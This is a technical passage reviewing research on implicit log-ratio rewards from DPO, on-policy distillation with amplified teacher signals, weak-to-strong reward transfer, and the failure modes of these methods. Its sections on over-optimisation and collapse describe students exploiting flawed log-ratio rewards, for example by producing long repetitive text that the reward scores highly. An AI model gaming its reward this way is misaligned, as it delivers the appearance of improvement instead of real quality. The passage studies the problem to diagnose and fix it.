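After chat training, explicit rewards were more accurate than implicit ones on every version of UltraFeedback, and most of the gap was already there with the original wording. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds by between 6 and 7 points, while translation lowered it by 9 to 11 points for explicit rewards and only about 3 for implicit ones.

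Razin and colleagues attribute that to the test responses, which use different words from the training responses even when they come from the same data set. If so, more training data should help, because it would cover more tokens. This explanation fits the results of Lin and colleagues, who trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback comparisons and found an average gap of less than 2 points on new ones.

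The mathematics results support the theory more strongly. Implicit rewards trained on RewardMATH ranked new solutions from that set almost perfectly, but did little better than chance on RewardBench's mathematics problems. Explicit rewards reached 98.8 per cent accuracy on the RewardBench problems. Razin and colleagues count the move between the two sets as a token-level shift because the subject stays the same, although the sets also contain different problems.

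Implicit rewards did as well as explicit rewards, or better, in several tests on a subject different from the training data. They were more accurate on code after training on either chat or mathematics, and after chat training they led by 22 points on RewardBench's mathematics problems. Neither kind of reward learned anything useful about chat from mathematics training, since every accuracy was below 50 per cent.

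Similarity between the training and test subjects is a poor guide to how well an implicit reward will perform. An implicit reward trained on chat scored 73.7 per cent on RewardBench's mathematics problems, while one trained on mathematics scored 51.5 per cent. Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit rewards sometimes perform better in a new domain.

Experiments with the largest Llama model ruled out two simpler causes of the gap. The first was that an implicit reward depends on hidden states throughout the response, while an explicit one usually depends only on the last. Training an explicit model on the average of all the hidden states left the pattern unchanged. The second was the implicit reward's use of a reference model, but removing the reference model didn't change the pattern either. The pattern also held with other learning rates and other values of β.

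### Judging without being able to write

Another possible explanation for the gap is that a model that provides an implicit reward also has to learn to write, which may be harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues prefer a similar explanation for DPO's weaker summaries.

Razin and colleagues prove that the argument doesn't hold for accuracy. Giving every correct response an implicit reward at least δ higher than every incorrect one never requires the total probability of correct responses to grow by more than a factor of e^(δ/β), which is about 2.7 when δ = β. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the tuned model can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one while producing a correct answer less than three times in a billion. This is possible because the log-ratio measures how much a response's probability has changed, however small that probability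 is.

They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are easy to check but hard to find. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. They generated networks of ten points, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing, each with one correct and one incorrect route. They then trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, to prefer the correct route.

On new networks, the implicit reward had an accuracy of 0.993 and the explicit reward had 0.980. When asked to write routes itself, with one attempt per network, the model with the implicit reward wrote no correct ones, even for the networks it had trained on.

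This shows that a model can learn to judge through its log-ratio without learning to write. It doesn't overturn Swamy and colleagues' findings, which are about the quality of the final models' output. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing may matter for that quality.

### Training a student beyond its teacher

A ranking test uses fixed responses, whereas training guided by a score changes the responses to raise that score. Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising while the responses get worse. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues extended the study of this problem to DPO and similar methods.

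Lin and colleagues measured a mild version of this pressure. They trained Gemma 2B with DPO, had it write eight responses to each prompt in a new set, and used a reward to choose the best and worst for a further round of DPO. The initial DPO training raised the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval from 5.9 to 10.1 per cent. Two of these further rounds raised it to 13.9 per cent with an explicit reward but only to 11.1 per cent with the model's own implicit reward. In both cases, nearly all of the additional gain came in the first of the two rounds.

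In 2026 several groups used log-ratios more directly, in a method called on-policy distillation. A student model writes responses, and a teacher model assigns a probability to each token. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's, which minimises the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, point out that this is also a form of reinforcement learning. Write S for the student, T for the teacher and R for any third model. Since

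ln S − ln T = (ln S − ln R) − (ln T − ln R)

minimising the divergence is the same as maximising

average of ln [T(y | x) / R(y | x)] − KL(S ‖ R), for y drawn from S

The reward is the log-ratio of the teacher to the reference model, and β is 1. R cancels, so its choice makes no difference. It starts to matter when the reward is multiplied by a factor λ. The best student is then proportional to

R(y | x) × [T(y | x) / R(y | x)]^λ

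With λ = 1, this distribution is the teacher's. A smaller λ puts it between the reference and the teacher, and a larger λ moves it past the teacher in the same direction. Goodfire used the same amplification, with α = λ − 1, to reveal rare behaviours, but here training builds it into the student.

Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make two teachers from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, one for mathematics and one for code. They then trained the original model on each teacher's log-ratio to the original. The scores are average accuracies in per cent on four mathematics contests and three sets of coding tasks.

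| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Student, λ = 1 | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |

With λ = 1 the student roughly matched its teacher, and with λ = 1.25 it did slightly better. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher's score only to 46.9, so stopping the teacher's training too early doesn't fully explain the student's advantage. The student's gain over its teacher is still small compared with the 30 points the teacher gained from its own training.

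The gains stopped soon after that. With λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy could fall. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student then fits the highest values of the log-ratio, including some due to bias. Responses also kept getting longer as λ rose.

An invented example shows how quickly a peak in the log-ratio can dominate the student's output as λ increases. Suppose the reference model gives a useless response once in a million attempts, and an accident of the teacher's training raised that response's log-ratio to 10. The teacher then gives the response 2 per cent of the time, which might go unnoticed. If all other responses have equal log-ratios, the best student gives the useless response 22 per cent of the time for λ = 1.25 and 77 per cent of the time for λ = 1.5.

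A larger teacher is harder to surpass. When Yang and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher, λ = 1.25 raised the 4-billion-parameter student's mathematics score from 42.6 to 45.3, far below the teacher's 59.7. The reference was the student's starting model, so the log-ratio also contained every difference between a large and a small model. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, using the teacher's earlier version as the reference gave better results. This agrees with the theory, because only the ratio between the teacher and its earlier version isolates what the teacher's reinforcement learning changed.

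### Borrowing a reward from a smaller model

The teacher need not be better than the student if the student learns only from how the teacher changed. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and used the log-ratio between the two versions as a reward for stronger students. Each student generated its own responses, and a KL penalty kept it near its starting point. Zhu and colleagues had earlier transferred the log-ratio from a pair of small models, but on a fixed set of responses. The table gives AIME accuracy in per cent.

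| Model | 2024, before | 2024, after | 2025, before | 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher (reinforcement learning) | 28.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B (teacher's log-ratio) | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill 7B (teacher's log-ratio) | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3 4B (teacher's log-ratio) | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

All three students improved, including two that started out better than the finished teacher. Ordinary distillation, which imitates the teacher, lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's 2024 score from 56.7 to about 50. The log-ratio leaves out the weaknesses the small model had before its reinforcement learning.

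The method credits each token with only that token's log-ratio and ignores its effect on later tokens, so the reward derivation, which is proved for whole responses, applies only approximately. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026), a later variant, uses the same log-ratio but does not assume that the teacher's training reached the optimum at which the log-ratio would equal the reward.

Feng and colleagues also looked at where the signal fails. They got the best results when students wrote only the first 2,000 tokens of each response during training. With 6,000 tokens, Qwen3 1.7B moved further in the direction that the log-ratio favours, but its average accuracy on the two competitions was 45.6 per cent, compared with 48.8 per cent at 2,000 tokens. In their explanation, text late in a long response no longer resembles anything the small teacher would write, so both versions of the teacher give it low probability.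 The ratio of two poorly determined probabilities can be large without meaning much.

In some pairings of teacher and student, accuracy rose with average reward, but in others the run with the higher average reward was less accurate. The best strength for the KL penalty also differed between pairings, which is expected because the scale of the log-ratio depends on the unknown β used in the teacher's training.

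Feng and colleagues respond with a simple controller. It strengthens the penalty by 1 per cent whenever the average log-ratio of the student's likely tokens is positive, and weakens it by 1 per cent whenever the average is negative. After an early adjustment, the average reward moved towards zero. The controller in effect stops the student from maximising the reward, but the reward can still influence which of several likely tokens the student chooses.

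### Collapse into repetition

On-policy distillation can also fail completely. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, compared a successful run with a failed one, in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model taught a 1.7-billion-parameter base model. They describe the teacher's log-probability as the reward, but training weights each token by the log-ratio of the teacher's probability to the current student's. The table gives the failed run's results on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026.

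| | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19.6% | 0.2% | 5.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 3,090 | 1,180 | 8,160 |
| Responses cut off at the length limit | 2.1% | 4.1% | 99.4% |
| Severe repetition | 0% | 4.2% | 38.0% |

The training loss in the failed run fell as smoothly as in the successful one, and the student came to favour the responses that the teacher scored highly, so the fault lay in the scores. Before any training, Cui and colleagues ranked the student's responses by their average log-ratio per token. In the successful pairing, the top responses were more often correct and closer to the teacher's usual length. In the failed pairing, they were long, repetitive and almost never correct, although the teacher hardly ever produces such text. Teachers with 8 and 30 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

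Averaging over tokens may explain this. The average log-ratio of teacher to student over the student's own responses is minus a KL divergence, so it is normally negative. Once a text starts repeating itself, both models can predict the next token almost perfectly, and the log-ratio is close to zero. If 200 ordinary tokens average −0.3 and the student then repeats a sentence for 800 tokens, the average for the whole response rises to about −0.06. Training lowers the probability of the ordinary tokens and barely changes that of the repeated ones.

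Cui and colleagues tried two remedies without changing the teacher. The first was to ignore every response that reached the length limit, which let the student recover from the collapse. Average accuracy over four contests rose from 10.2 to 13.2 per cent, although only about a tenth of the responses still contributed to training. With the 8-billion-parameter teacher, the average gain was 0.5 points, and accuracy fell on two of the contests. The second remedy was to start with a student that had already been tuned on demonstrations and rarely repeated itself. It never collapsed and reached 16.4 per cent, but it was also stronger to begin with.

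Even when distillation succeeded, the log-ratio made correct solutions more frequent without adding new ones. The trained students solved more problems at the first attempt, but their advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew. After up to 1,024 attempts per problem and a manual check of the solutions, Cui and colleagues found no AIME problem that a student could solve only after distillation. They tested only small models on mathematics.

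### Proposals for a safer signal

Several papers from the second half of 2026 address the weakness of using a single λ. *REOPD* (2026) argues that one factor for all tokens amplifies extreme log-ratios and that developers have to find a new value for each training set-up. It proposes scaling the reward according to its reliability. *D²-OPD* (2026) points out that the same λ can take students to different distances from their teachers, because the distance also depends on the scale of the log-ratios. If one teacher's log-ratios are twice as large as another's, λ = 1.25 adds twice as much to them. The method therefore sets the direction and the distance separately. *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (2026) keeps the method of Feng and colleagues but selects which tokens the student learns from.

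These proposals still use the log-ratio as the guide. *RISE* (2026) alternates reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers with distillation from an extrapolated copy of the model. It extrapolates the change in the model's parameters, not in its log-ratios. Without the checked answers, the model had no outside check, and each round amplified its previous change until it wrote text that never stopped. The full method improved accuracy, but the range of safe extrapolation narrowed as training went on.
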